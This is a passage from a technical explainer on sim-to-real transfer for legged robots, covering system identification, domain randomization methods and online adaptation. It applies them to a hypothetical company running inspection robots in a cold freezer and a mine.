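Here $\tau$ is the torque driving the joint, $\omega$ is the joint's speed and $I$ is its inertia, or resistance to changes in speed. The drag $d\,\omega$ grows with speed, while the friction $\tau_C$ is the same at every speed. The developer sends the joint a known series of commands, records how it moves, and looks for values of $I$, $d$ and $\tau_C$ that make the simulated joint move the same way.

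At a steady speed the left side is zero, so the torque equals $d\,\omega+\tau_C$. Suppose a joint needs 5 Nm to turn at 1 radian per second and 9 Nm to turn at 3 (invented figures). The extra 2 radians per second require another 4 Nm, so $d$ is 2 Nm per radian per second and $\tau_C$ is 3 Nm. The inertia then follows from how quickly the joint speeds up under a larger torque.

A whole robot has dozens of such numbers, so a computer has to search for them. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, describe a method called PACE that works in four steps:

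1. The developer hangs the robot in the air and commands its joints to swing back and forth at a rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds, while its sensors record the joint angles.
2. The simulator sends the same commands to 4,096 simulated copies of the robot, each with different settings.
3. A program scores each copy by the average squared difference between its joint angles and the real ones.
4. A search algorithm draws new settings close to those of the best copies, and the process repeats until the error stops falling.

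PACE fits four numbers per joint: the three in the equation above and the error in the angle sensor's zero point. It also fits one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with 12 joints. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

The researchers then trained policies for ANYmal and commanded the real robot to walk at 1 m/s. The robot lost control after about three seconds when it used a policy trained only on its design data, and a crane caught it. With a policy trained on the fitted settings, it walked steadily at about 0.85 m/s.

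### When several answers fit the same recording

A simulated robot can reproduce a recording perfectly and still have the wrong settings. In the joint example, suppose the developer had recorded the joint only at 1 radian per second. A drag of 2 and a friction of 3 would give the measured 5 Nm, but so would a drag of 4 and a friction of 1. In a quick step at 8 radians per second, the first pair, which is correct, gives a resistance of 19 Nm, while the second gives 33 Nm.

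Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, published a method that looks for motions without this problem. Their program, IDTD, changes each simulated setting slightly and records how the motion changes. A setting gets a low score if changes in the other settings could produce the same effect. For two settings, the core of the score is

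$$1-\rho^2,\qquad \rho=\frac{\sum_t a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2\,\sum_t b_t^2}}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the effects of the two settings at time $t$. In the joint example, an increase in $d$ adds torque in proportion to speed, and an increase in $\tau_C$ adds the same torque at any speed. Recording at one speed gives a score of 0. Recording at 1 and 3 radians per second gives 0.2, and recording at 0.1 and 3 gives 0.47. A developer who wants to separate drag from friction should therefore record very slow motion as well as fast motion.

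IDTD divides a ten-second recording into five parts and, for each setting, counts only the part that reveals it best, so one part can reveal friction and another inertia. In simulated tests on a Go2 with 50 unknown settings, IDTD's average error was 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for an earlier method of choosing motions and 11.2% for ordinary walking commands. Policies trained on IDTD's settings fell in 0.7% of simulated trials. Policies fell in 2.6% of trials with settings fitted to ordinary walking and 22% with no fitting, so most of the improvement came from fitting the settings at all.

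On a real K1 humanoid, IDTD's settings reduced the error in predicting new motions by 14%, compared with 12% for settings obtained from ordinary motions. Shin and colleagues report only limited improvements in controlling the real robot. They suggest that its onboard sensors may reveal too few of the settings.

This problem also arises in the freezer, because thick grease and a weak battery both slow a leg down. If the company fits both from joint angles alone, the search may attribute the battery's effect to the grease. The company should measure the battery's voltage and current directly and fix those values before the search starts. Bjelonic and colleagues similarly fix the gains, which set how hard a joint's controller pulls towards its target angle, because multiplying the gains, inertia and drag by the same factor would hardly change the motion. Fitting a thermal network to temperatures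 alone has the same problem.

### Learning the joint's behaviour from data

Some joints, such as ANYmal's, which contain springs, don't follow a simple formula. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the formula with an actuator network, a neural network that predicts a joint's torque. Its inputs are recent joint speeds and recent gaps between the commanded and actual angles, according to *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues, 2024). Developers train the network on recordings from the real robot and then run it inside the simulator.

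Training an actuator network requires measured torques, which many robots can't provide. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, the 2019 network used about four minutes of torque recordings, while PACE needs about 20 seconds of joint-angle recordings. The ANYmal robot walked about equally well with policies trained using PACE and using a newer actuator network. In the hanging test, the network's simulated joint angles were off by about 5°.

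In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained such a network without torque sensors. Their network adds a small correction to each commanded joint angle so that the simulated robot follows the real recording more closely. They trained it on 6.5 minutes of recorded walking by a G1 humanoid. Walking puts a load on the joints that a hanging robot doesn't experience, but a recording of it is difficult to replay in simulation. If the simulated robot starts 2 mm too high, the force under its feet is about half what it should be, so they trained further networks to estimate the right starting position.

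The policies trained with the corrected simulator used 20% less torque when the real robot ran, and reduced its error by 43% when it had to push with a requested force. When an operator commanded 3 m/s, the robot ran at 3.1 m/s under the new policy, but overheated within seconds under a comparison policy trained with more randomization and no correction. The correction came only from walking data, so it evidently captured something about the joints that also applies to running.

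### A warm fit describes a warm robot

None of these methods includes temperature as an input. PACE assumes that temperature has only a mild effect while the robot is recording, and Bjelonic and colleagues list temperature and ageing among its limitations. If the company fits the simulator to its robot in a room at 20 °C, the simulator will have the robot's friction at 20 °C. With ordinary grease, friction at −25 °C would be about six times as high, according to an estimate from the TwinSpin measurements.

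Fey and colleagues observe that temperature effects are hard to identify from short recordings because motors change temperature slowly. A Go2's thigh motor has a time constant of 26 minutes, so a 6.5-minute recording covers only 22% of its warm-up, and a 20-second recording covers about 1%. Neither covers enough of the temperature range for a network to learn how temperature changes friction.

PACE's short recordings can be an advantage if the developer makes several. The joint's temperature barely changes during a 20-second recording, so each fit describes the robot at one known temperature. The company could leave the robot in the freezer overnight, then record it before it has warmed up and again after 10, 30 and 60 minutes of work. The four fits would give four points on the friction-temperature curve. Because the robot hangs in the air during these recordings, the company should also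 record some careful walking to check friction under load.

The seals need to be in place during these recordings because they can add a lot of static friction, which the motor must overcome before the joint moves. In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged Lenovo robot with waterproof joints. Removing a joint's sealing rings reduced its static friction by 70%. With the seals on, friction in a lower-leg joint was 0.44 Nm, about nine times that of the equivalent joint on a Unitree Go1. This friction would be easy to overlook because it is only 1% of the joint's maximum torque.

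The researchers compared three ways of training the robot:

| Training method | In a second simulator | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization, without static friction | Best performance | Walked backwards, fell when walking forwards |
| Actuator network | Failed | Walked unsteadily on flat ground, couldn't climb stairs |
| Randomization including static friction | Jittered, but climbed stairs | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

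The method that did best in simulation did worst on the real robot because neither simulator included the friction. The comparison is a little unfair to the actuator network, whose training data came from one robot walking backwards on flat ground. Hu and colleagues also don't report how many trials they ran.

The researchers got a working policy by drawing the friction from a range of 0 to 1.2 times the measured value, so that some episodes were easy enough to learn from. When they used only the measured value, the robot learned to stand still. They suspect that the random movements at the start of training were too weak to overcome the friction. Raising the friction gradually produced a policy that made the real robot shake.

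A sealed robot in a freezer has stiff seals and thick grease, so a range that stops at 1.2 times the warm friction value would miss most of the increase. The result suggests that the company could fit the friction in the cold, then train with joint friction ranging from nearly zero to somewhat above the fitted value.

### Shifting the whole distribution

A fit produces one best value for each setting. SimOpt, the method in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), adjusts the training distribution itself. It trains a policy on the current distribution $p_i$ and runs that policy on the real robot. It then runs the same policy in many simulated worlds and measures the difference $D$ between each simulated motion and the real one. The next distribution, $p_{i+1}$, gives more weight to worlds where the difference is small:

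$$\min_{p_{i+1}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{i+1}}\big[D(\text{simulated motion in }\xi,\ \text{real motion})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}(p_{i+1}\,\|\,p_i)\le\epsilon$$

The cycle then repeats with a new policy. The condition on the right limits how far the distribution may move in one round. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. Without the limit, the program might move to simulated worlds where the current policy has never trained, which would make the comparison unreliable.

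For two bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$, the divergence is the square of the distance between their centres, divided by $2\sigma^2$. Suppose the company starts with floor friction centred on 0.8, with a spread of 0.1, and sets $\epsilon$ to 0.5. The centre can then move by at most 0.1 per round. If the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.2, moving the centre there takes at least six rounds, each with a new policy and a new run on the ice. The early policies have trained mostly on dry floors, so the robot needs a safety line.

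The objective also favours narrow distributions. The average difference is smallest when all the weight is on the single best-matching world, and the limit only slows the approach to it. A narrow range is fine for leg length, which doesn't change, but frost varies, so the company would need recordings from several days and a minimum width for the range. Otherwise, a few runs just after defrosting could narrow the range to frost-free floors.

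### Letting the policy's progress set the width

Other methods widen each range as far as the policy can handle, without using real recordings. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, described in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), starts from one simulated world based on measurements of the real hand. It repeatedly picks a setting, fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range, and draws the other settings at random from their current ranges. Once it has enough scores at that edge, it moves the edge outwards if their average is above an upper threshold and inwards if it is below a lower one.

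OpenAI hypothesized that if the simulated worlds vary enough, a network with memory can't memorize a separate solution for each one and has to learn to adjust to whatever world it is in. This is the main argument for very wide ranges. It depends on the policy having some memory, because a policy that receives only the current observation can't distinguish a cold joint from a heavy load.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, state the goal of widening as a formula. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

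$$\max_{p}\ H(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success})\ge\alpha$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures variety. For a setting drawn evenly from a range of width $w$, the entropy is $\log w$, so a wider range has higher entropy. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the lowest acceptable success rate, and decides what counts as success.

The researchers illustrate the method with a cart that has to hold its place on a frictionless slope. Suppose its motor can push with at most half the cart's weight. Gravity pulls the cart downhill with a force equal to its weight times the sine of the slope angle, so the cart can hold still only on slopes of up to 30°. If training draws slopes uniformly from $-w$ to $w$ and the policy succeeds wherever success is possible, its success rate is $30/w$ for any $w$ above 30°.

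| Lowest acceptable success rate | Widest range of slopes | Share of impossible episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −33° to 33° | 10% |
| 75% | −40° to 40° | 25% |
| 50% | −60° to 60° | 50% |

(DORAEMON uses curved distributions instead of even ones, so its actual ranges would differ.) The example shows that a low success rate in training needn't mean a bad policy, because the failures may all be on slopes that no policy could handle. Tiboni and colleagues used a success rate of 50% in all their experiments. But on two of six simulated tasks, performance later declined, which the researchers think was probably because some worlds were too hard or impossible.

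The program reuses ordinary training episodes to decide how far to widen the ranges. It weights each past episode by its probability under the proposed distribution divided by its probability under the old one, then calculates the weighted success rate. If that rate is too low, the program moves back to easier settings.

In the real test, a robot arm pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass towards a target. The researchers varied 17 settings and counted a push as successful if the box ended within 3 cm of the target.

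| Training | Success in simulation | Success in 30 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed world | 15% | 13% |
| Widest ranges from the start | 0.02% | 0% |
| OpenAI's automatic method | 30% | 27% |
| LSDR, which moves towards a chosen range | 38% | 47% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

The policies trained on the widest ranges from the start learned nothing useful, even though those ranges included every world in the simulated test. Training worked when the ranges started narrow and widened gradually. This method's lead over LSDR on the real arm is less certain, at 18 successes to 14.

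Neither widening method uses any information about the company's site. The range stops growing where the policy starts to fail, which could be at a friction coefficient of 0.3 when the freezer floor has 0.1. The company should take the limits from the survey and check that the final distribution reaches them. If it doesn't, the company needs to train the policy further or use a different robot.

### The case for narrow ranges

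Wide ranges can make a robot slow and cautious. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained Laikago, an early four-legged robot from Unitree, without randomizing its dynamics, and it trotted and paced on real ground. When they randomized its mass, inertia, joint gains and command delay, its top trotting speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on the real robot.

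Randomization didn't always make the policy more robust, even to the settings it covered. In simulated tests of a pacing policy that received no estimate of the body's speed, varying the settings halved the extra load the robot could carry, from 18 to 9 kg. Its tolerance for delay rose from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the real robot's delay was under 4, so the added tolerance didn't make up for the lost strength.

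Varying one setting that mattered worked much better. Without randomization, the robot could cope with delays of up to 17 milliseconds. When the researchers varied only the delay in training, up to 20 milliseconds, it could cope with 32. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend using simulation to find which settings the robot is sensitive to, and varying only those.

Their success without randomization doesn't show that the same approach would work in the freezer or the mine. They reported no tests of floor friction because it had caused them little trouble. The simulated robot trotted up an 11° slope, but the real one managed only 4°, far less steep than a typical mine ramp.

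The more recent evidence for narrow ranges comes from work with better simulation models. Fey and colleagues write that humanoid developers have been moving towards less randomization and more accurate simulation, and their own running results support this. Bjelonic and colleagues say that accurate fitting let ANYmal walk with straighter knees, which takes less energy. They report 32% less energy per metre than in earlier tests. However, the earlier tests used an older ANYmal model and took place at 26 °C, while the new ones took place at 10 °C, so the new policy may not account for the whole reduction.

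*Sampling Strategies for Robust Universal Quadrupedal Locomotion Policies* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about joint gains, finding that they need substantial randomization. But it trains one policy for many different four-legged robots. A developer can't fit the simulator to a robot the policy hasn't yet been used on, so the range has to cover the differences between robots.

Separating the robot from its surroundings resolves much of the dispute. Bjelonic and colleagues and Fey and colleagues stopped varying the robot's own dynamics but still varied floor friction, terrain and pushes. Their results support narrow ranges for properties that a developer can measure and that stay constant. In a freezer, joint friction and battery resistance change, so the company needs wide ranges for them even with perfect measurements. It can still keep the range narrow at any one temperature.

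### Random forces and suggested ranges

Choosing a range for every setting takes a lot of work. Campanaro and colleagues avoid most of it by adding random torques to the joints in simulation. Their method, ERFI, changes the usual formula for a joint's torque to

$$\tau=K_p(\theta^*-\theta)-K_d\,\omega+\tau_{\text{random}}$$

where $\theta^*$ is the angle the policy asks for, $\theta$ is the actual angle, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are the gains. In half of the simulated robots, the random torque changes at every control step, which imitates delays and uneven friction. In the other half, it stays constant for the whole episode, which imitates a heavier load or a badly calibrated joint. With the $K_p$ of 80 Nm per radian that the researchers used for ANYmal C, a constant 20 Nm shifts the angle at which the joint settles by a quarter of a radian, or 14°.

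The developer chooses only two numbers, the largest torque of each type. In simulated stair tests with unexpected loads, pushes and floor friction, the method did about as well as an actuator network combined with ordinary randomization. The test simulator also used an actuator network for the joints, which favoured the policy trained with one, so this is a good result for the method. Campanaro and colleagues compared the methods only in simulation, but they also had a real ANYmal C walk over rough ground outdoors and a real Unitree A1 recover from slips on wet ground.

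Random torques imitate cold poorly. Thick grease resists a joint in both directions, whereas a constant torque resists it in one direction and helps it in the other. In the earlier example of a knee at −25 °C, ordinary grease takes 40 Nm from the joint. A constant 40 Nm torque would weaken a forward swing by that much but strengthen the backward swing by the same amount. These torques also don't reproduce the loss from a weak battery, which grows with speed. The company could simulate the effects of cold explicitly and use small random torques to cover minor unknown errors.

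A language model can also propose the ranges. DrEureka, a method from 2024, first trains a policy and tests it while changing one physical setting at a time, to find the values at which it still works. It then gives those values to a language model, which suggests a range for each setting. The best-known demonstration was a four-legged robot balancing on a yoga ball. A language model's training text may include the facts that ice is slippery and that batteries weaken in the cold, so the model could suggest sensible first ranges for the freezer. But that text would not include how much frost forms by this particular door. The method's first step also has the weakness of testing settings one at a time.

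### Ranges for the freezer and the mine

The company can combine these methods by asking how well it knows each setting's value and how much that value changes while the robot works.

| Setting | How to find it | Range for the freezer | Range for the mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inertia and command delay | One PACE-style fit | Narrow | Narrow |
| Joint temperature | Readings from supervised shifts | From −25 °C to the warmest reading | From the coolest start to the shutdown limit |
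| Joint friction at a given temperature | Fits at several temperatures, with seals on | The fitted curve, plus a margin for wear and differences between robots | The warm part of the same curve, with the same margin |
| Battery resistance | Current pulses on a cold and a warm battery | From the warm value to the coldest | Changes with charge and age only |
| Floor friction | Drag tests | From the iciest patch to dry floor | From the wettest ramp to dry rock |

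The box-pushing results suggest starting training near the warm, dry values and widening the ranges towards their full limits as the policy improves. The company should then score the policy separately on difficult combinations of conditions, such as a cold start on ice.

A team that owns several robots should fit the simulator's settings to more than one of them. Bjelonic and colleagues say that the same fitted settings work across different ANYmal units, though wear and firmware still cause small differences. A used robot with worn seals may have less friction than a new one, so the margin should extend below the fitted curve as well as above it.

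### One policy for both sites, or one for each?

The freezer and the mine share few conditions. A policy for the freezer can train entirely on frost and cold joints, without learning to climb over rubble. Based on the Laikago result, training for unnecessary conditions could slow the robot by nearly a fifth. Training a second policy may also take only minutes or hours on one graphics card.

Two policies bring their own risks, however. Staff could load the wrong one, and every change to the robot requires two rounds of testing. Suppose separate policies succeed in 98% of inspections at their own site and 60% at the other, while one shared policy succeeds in 96% at both (all invented figures). If staff load the wrong policy for a share $e$ of inspections, the separate policies succeed in

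$$98\%-38\%\times e$$

of them. The shared policy is better once $e$ exceeds about 5%, or one inspection in 19. A simple check of the robot's location before it starts could keep the error rate well below that, so separate policies would win here.

If a robot meets both sets of conditions in one shift, it needs a single policy that covers both. A freezer robot that also visits a warm dock can't stop between the two for someone to change its policy, so its policy has to cover the freezer, the dock and the passage between them. A shared policy also makes more sense for a company with fifty slightly different freezers than for one with a freezer and a mine. The differences among the freezers give the policy useful variety in training, and a new freezer will probably resemble one it has trained for.

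A compromise is to train one policy on moderate versions of all the conditions, then continue training a copy for each site using that site's slopes and friction.

### Do large models make matching unnecessary?

Developers increasingly train large models on data from many robots and places, hoping that enough variety will cover a new site. Similarly, Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Unified Legged Locomotion*, trained one policy in simulation on 50 legged robots with millions of body variations, and widened the variations as the policy improved. The policy then controlled real humanoids and four-legged robots that it had not trained on.

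Their result is good evidence that variety in training can replace an exact match to the robot's body. It is much weaker evidence about workplace conditions, because training can cover a million leg lengths without including thick grease.

Recordings from real robots capture physical effects that nobody thought to simulate. A model trained on enough freezer recordings might learn to handle stiff joints without anyone writing a formula for them. But if only one in a thousand recordings comes from a freezer, the model may still do poorly there, like the policy trained on too few cold episodes. Freezers and mines are probably rare in most collections, because people record robots where it is convenient.

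Large models trained on real data also tend to direct a robot's arms or hands, while a faster controller, usually trained in simulation, handles balance. In a walking inspection robot, ice and cold joints affect that controller most. A large model may make it easier to recognize a frosted label or an unfamiliar valve, but the company would still have to match the controller's training to the floor and the temperature.

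A small amount of the right data may be more useful than a large amount from elsewhere. Fey and colleagues needed only 6.5 minutes of walking data to improve the same robot's running, jumping and pushing. The company would learn more about its robot's joints from an hour of recordings in its own freezer, spread over a cold start and a full warm-up, than from thousands of hours recorded in warm laboratories.

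## Can a robot adjust to conditions after it is deployed?

A robot can adjust to its site by measuring a condition with a sensor, by inferring it from how the robot has recently moved, or by continuing to learn at the site. Measuring and inferring give the policy more information but don't change the trained network, so they are reliable only in conditions the developer simulated. Continued learning changes the network and can prepare it for conditions outside its original training range, but the robot has to practise on the real floor and may fall.

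Adjusting pays only when conditions vary and call for different behaviour. Let $R(b,\xi)$ be the return from behaviour $b$ in world $\xi$, and let $q(\xi)$ be how often the robot meets that world at work. The most it can gain from knowing which world it is in is

$$\sum_\xi q(\xi)\max_b R(b,\xi)\;-\;\max_b\sum_\xi q(\xi)R(b,\xi)$$

In an invented example, a brisk gait scores 10 with warm joints and 2 with cold ones, while a careful gait scores 6 with either. If the joints are cold half the time, each gait averages 6, but a robot that uses the brisk gait when they are warm and the careful gait when they are cold averages 8. If the joints are always cold, the robot gains nothing from knowing their temperature, because the developer can train it to use the careful gait.

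### Giving the policy a voltage reading

*Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* measures the benefit of giving a control policy the battery's voltage as an input. The researchers flew a 38 g drone with three policies, all trained with the same simulated battery. One policy had the standard thrust limit, and the other two had a limit 25% higher. Only one of those two received the voltage, which was smoothed over about 10 seconds so that it reflected the battery's condition more than individual bursts of power.

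| Policy | Average error on a circle at 3.84 m/s | Time for 20 laps of a race course |
|---|---|---|
| Standard limit, no voltage reading | 14.3 cm | 106.2 s |
| Higher limit, no voltage reading | 8.5 cm | 99.8 s |
| Higher limit, voltage reading | 7.2 cm | 95.2 s |

The reading reduced the error by 15% and the race time by 4.5%. Simulating the battery can't explain these gains, because the comparison policy trained with the same battery model. The researchers didn't train a policy without the model, so the contribution of simulating the battery is unknown.

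On a slower circle, at 3.36 m/s, all three policies had an error of about 4 cm. The reading evidently helps most when the drone needs nearly all its thrust. A cold battery likewise matters mainly during a walking robot's quick steps. The drone's firmware also raised the power to the motors as the voltage fell, so the reading might help more on a robot that doesn't do this.

Wrong sensor readings can also worsen the performance of a policy that uses them. In simulation, the researchers gave a drone with a full battery the voltage recorded on a flight with a weaker battery, and its error on the circle rose substantially. In the race, a wrong reading slowed the drone by 1.8% with the weaker battery and made almost no difference with the full one. A developer who adds a sensor should therefore include wrong and missing readings in training.

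### What a thermometer could add

Most tests of robots that adjust to temperature readings have involved hot joints. Many servo motors already report their temperature, current and voltage, but developers tend to use these readings only for logs and automatic shutdowns. *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2026) uses them to correct a robot arm's commands. It adds a small network, TeAR, between the arm's policy and the motor controller, and leaves the policy unchanged. TeAR multiplies each command by one number and adds another, and both numbers depend on the readings. When all the readings are normal, it does not change the commands.

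TeAR was tested on a cheap real arm that had to lift an object, with 20 trials per condition. With cool joints, the arm succeeded every time with or without TeAR. With a shoulder joint above 50 °C, it succeeded 17 times with TeAR and 15 times without. With a hot shoulder and wrist, it succeeded 17 times with TeAR and 14 times without. Differences of two or three trials could easily be due to chance.

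The gains were larger in simulation. For one policy, TeAR raised success by an average of 18 percentage points across seven kinds of motor stress, while a network that inferred the stress from recent motion lowered it by 4 points. The comparison favours TeAR because the simulator calculated each fault from the same readings that TeAR received. The researchers also tested TeAR after changing how the simulated motors responded to heat, current and voltage, so that they no longer matched its training. Success was 26% without correction, 32% with TeAR and 31% with a simple formula that reversed the expected loss of strength, so a developer could reasonably start with the formula.

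TeAR would not adjust to cold. Its simulated motors start to weaken at 43 °C, so it would treat a joint at −25 °C as healthy. The walking policy of Qian and colleagues also receives motor temperatures, but its training never included air below 0 °C.

The main advantage of a thermometer in the freezer is that it works before the robot moves. A robot that has stood in an aisle all night can't infer that its joints are stiff until it uses them, and it may slip on its first step. A policy trained to use temperature readings could begin with short, slow steps.

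However, friction at the same temperature can differ greatly depending on the grease. The company would have to train with the friction curve of its own joints, or let the policy combine the temperature with evidence from the robot's motion.

Cold shows up mainly as voltage sag under load, so a voltage reading from a resting battery gives little information by itself. The robot could measure the sag and the current while standing up, before it walks, then calculate the battery's resistance and pass it to the policy.

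### Teacher and student policies

No convenient sensor measures floor friction, so a robot has to infer it from how its feet and joints move. Developers usually train it to do this with a teacher policy and a student policy, as in the camera-failure tests described earlier. The teacher receives privileged information, which is available in the simulator but which the real robot can't measure directly. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) used this method to train ANYmal in two stages.

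1. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. Besides the ordinary sensor readings, it received the true friction, the forces on the feet and the shape of the ground around them. A small network compressed these facts into a summary, $l$.
2. They trained the student to copy the teacher, using a record of recent joint and body movements instead of the privileged facts. Its training minimized

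$$\|a_{\text{student}}-a_{\text{teacher}}\|^2+\|l_{\text{student}}-l_{\text{teacher}}\|^2$$

where $a$ is the command each policy would give. The student has to match both the teacher's command and its summary of the surroundings.

During the second stage, the student controls the simulated robot while the teacher supplies the correct command for each situation. This lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes, which it wouldn't encounter if the teacher controlled the robot. Only the student runs on the real robot.

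The method separates learning to walk from learning to recognize the ground. A single policy learning both by trial and error would get no direct feedback on whether it had judged the friction correctly. Although the simulated ground was rigid, the real ANYmal walked through mud, snow and rubble. It also completed four one-hour missions in DARPA's underground contest without a failure in walking.

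### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for Unitree's A1 robot. It keeps the teacher's walking policy and changes only where that policy gets its summary of the conditions.

In the first phase, the simulator provides 17 values: the size and position of the payload, the strength of each motor, the floor friction and the local ground height. An encoder compresses them into eight numbers, which the policy receives along with its sensor readings. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps the robot walk.

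In the second phase, another network, the adaptation module, learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half second of movements and commands. The correct numbers are available in simulation, so this is ordinary supervised learning. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second and the policy issues 100 commands a second. The first phase took about a day on a desktop computer and the second took three hours.

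The researchers compared several policies in simulated worlds whose settings extended slightly beyond the training ranges.

| Information the policy received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| True conditions | 76.2% |
| Eight numbers estimated from motion | 73.5% |
| No information about conditions | 62.4% |
| Estimates of the physical facts themselves | 56.5% |

Estimating the eight numbers gave about 80% of the benefit of knowing the true conditions. Estimating the conditions directly did worse than having no information. Kumar and colleagues point out that different physical settings can produce the same motion. The eight numbers partly avoid this problem because they need to be accurate only where a difference in conditions changes what the robot should do.

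The real A1, with plastic on its feet, crossed an oiled plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It also carried 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate, though it had trained with at most 6 kg. With the adaptation module switched off, it rarely fell under heavy loads but couldn't move forward with more than 8 kg.

Later work applies the idea to other machines and longer histories. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes one policy that controls a variety of legged and wheeled robots by using a long record of their motion. *DexFormer* (2026) describes a similar policy for robot hands, also without a separate adaptation module. In *SkyDreamer* (2025), Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues trained a racing drone to estimate the top speed its motors could still reach as the battery drained. The drone adjusted its path accordingly and flew at up to 21 m/s. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with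 reading the battery voltage directly on the same drone.

Some newer methods estimate named quantities instead of a hidden summary. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) lists examples that estimate payload, friction or the robot's centre of mass. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, methods that use a hidden summary emphasize fast adaptation to what the task needs. Named estimates have a practical advantage for safety, because staff can check an estimated friction of 0.3 against a drag test, which they can't do with a hidden summary of eight unlabelled numbers.

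### What motion can't reveal

An adaptation module learns from simulated robots, so it has the same gaps as the policy. Kumar and colleagues say that the training range should include the conditions the robot will face. They trained with motor strengths from 90% to 110% of normal, but in the knee-joint example, the cold joint with ordinary grease has only 25% of its usual torque left for a quick step. The module would still output eight numbers, but they might describe a different condition from training, such as a heavy payload. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a method that identifies changes in a robot's trunk mass and in how far its joints can move, and leaves broader changes in the motors to future work.

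A robot also can't infer that a floor is icy before its foot slips. If the foot holds, the robot can infer only that friction was high enough for that step. If the step needed a coefficient of friction of 0.15, the robot would move the same way on floors with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8. At eight footfalls a second, a half-second record covers about four footfalls, so the module may also lose the evidence of a patch of ice soon after the robot leaves it.

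Different faults can look alike in the same way. In the knee-joint example, a cold battery and low-temperature grease leave 46 Nm of torque for a quick step. A warm joint would deliver the same torque if its friction at the motor rose from 0.2 to 0.84 Nm, perhaps because of a damaged bearing. An adaptation module that receives only joint movements as input can't distinguish the two faults during that step.

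A cold battery and a damaged joint call for different responses. In a slow push, the joint with the cold battery delivers 68 Nm, while the damaged one still delivers 46 Nm, so moving more slowly solves much of the battery's problem but not the damaged joint's. A record of both slow and fast movements would help tell the two problems apart, as would current and voltage readings, which Kumar and colleagues' module doesn't receive.

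### Learning on the real floor

In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a 19 kg two-legged robot with small, pointed feet. They loaded it with 15 kg and, separately, had it walk on oiled plastic. Its original policy had trained with payloads of up to 3 kg and friction no lower than 0.4. With that policy, the robot failed all five trials in each condition.

The researchers had also trained a network in simulation to predict what the robot's body would do next from its recent movements and commands. For each condition, they recorded about 30 minutes of real movement and continued training the network on it. The policy then practised entirely inside the updated network rather than by trial and error on the real floor. After this, the real robot succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the oil.

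The recordings had to include varied behaviour. In a simulated test with a fixed amount of data, the retrained policy scored 0.15 when all the data came from one policy and 0.90 when it came from 320 versions saved during training. With data from only one policy, the prediction network could predict steady walking for a policy that collapsed immediately. Dai and colleagues used 20 versions on the real robot. They also limited each predicted run to two seconds, because prediction errors build up. With 20-second runs, the success rate in simulation on the slippery floor fell from 94% to 13%.

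Dai and colleagues also compared other methods in simulation, where the slippery floor had a friction coefficient of 0.25.

| Method | Success with 15 kg | Success on the slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Original narrow training ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with wide ranges | 70% | 95% |
| Payload and friction fitted to recorded motion | 96% | 0% |
| Practice inside the updated prediction network | 97% | 99% |

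The fitting method failed on the slippery floor because its friction estimate, 0.89, was too high. It could adjust only payload and friction, so some other difference in the motion may have distorted the friction estimate. Rapid Motor Adaptation did almost as well as the new method on the slippery floor without any practice there, because its training included friction values as low as 0.05. For ordinary ice, the company should first try training with a wider friction range and an adaptation module.

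*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses a prediction network differently, to plan a Go2 robot's commands. Fifty times a second, a program generates many possible command sequences, predicts the result of each and favours the best, rather than using a fixed response to each situation. At the site, the researchers updated only the part that predicts movement and kept the part that scores how good each result is.

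Researchers tested the robot on soft foam and, with slippery plastic around its feet, on Teflon-covered panels sloping at 3.0° and 5.7°. At first, the network predicted that a foot would hold when it actually slid. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, it predicted the slide, and the robot got further across both surfaces. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the real robot made little progress or made the policy worse. The planning ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics card, which would add to the load on a cold battery.

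### Falling while learning

Practicing on site is most dangerous in the conditions where a robot most needs the practice. Kumar and colleagues warn that even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to collect on rocky ground, because an unprepared robot would fall often and damage itself. Dai and colleagues had to collect data in conditions where their robot's original policy always failed, and they name safer data collection as future work.

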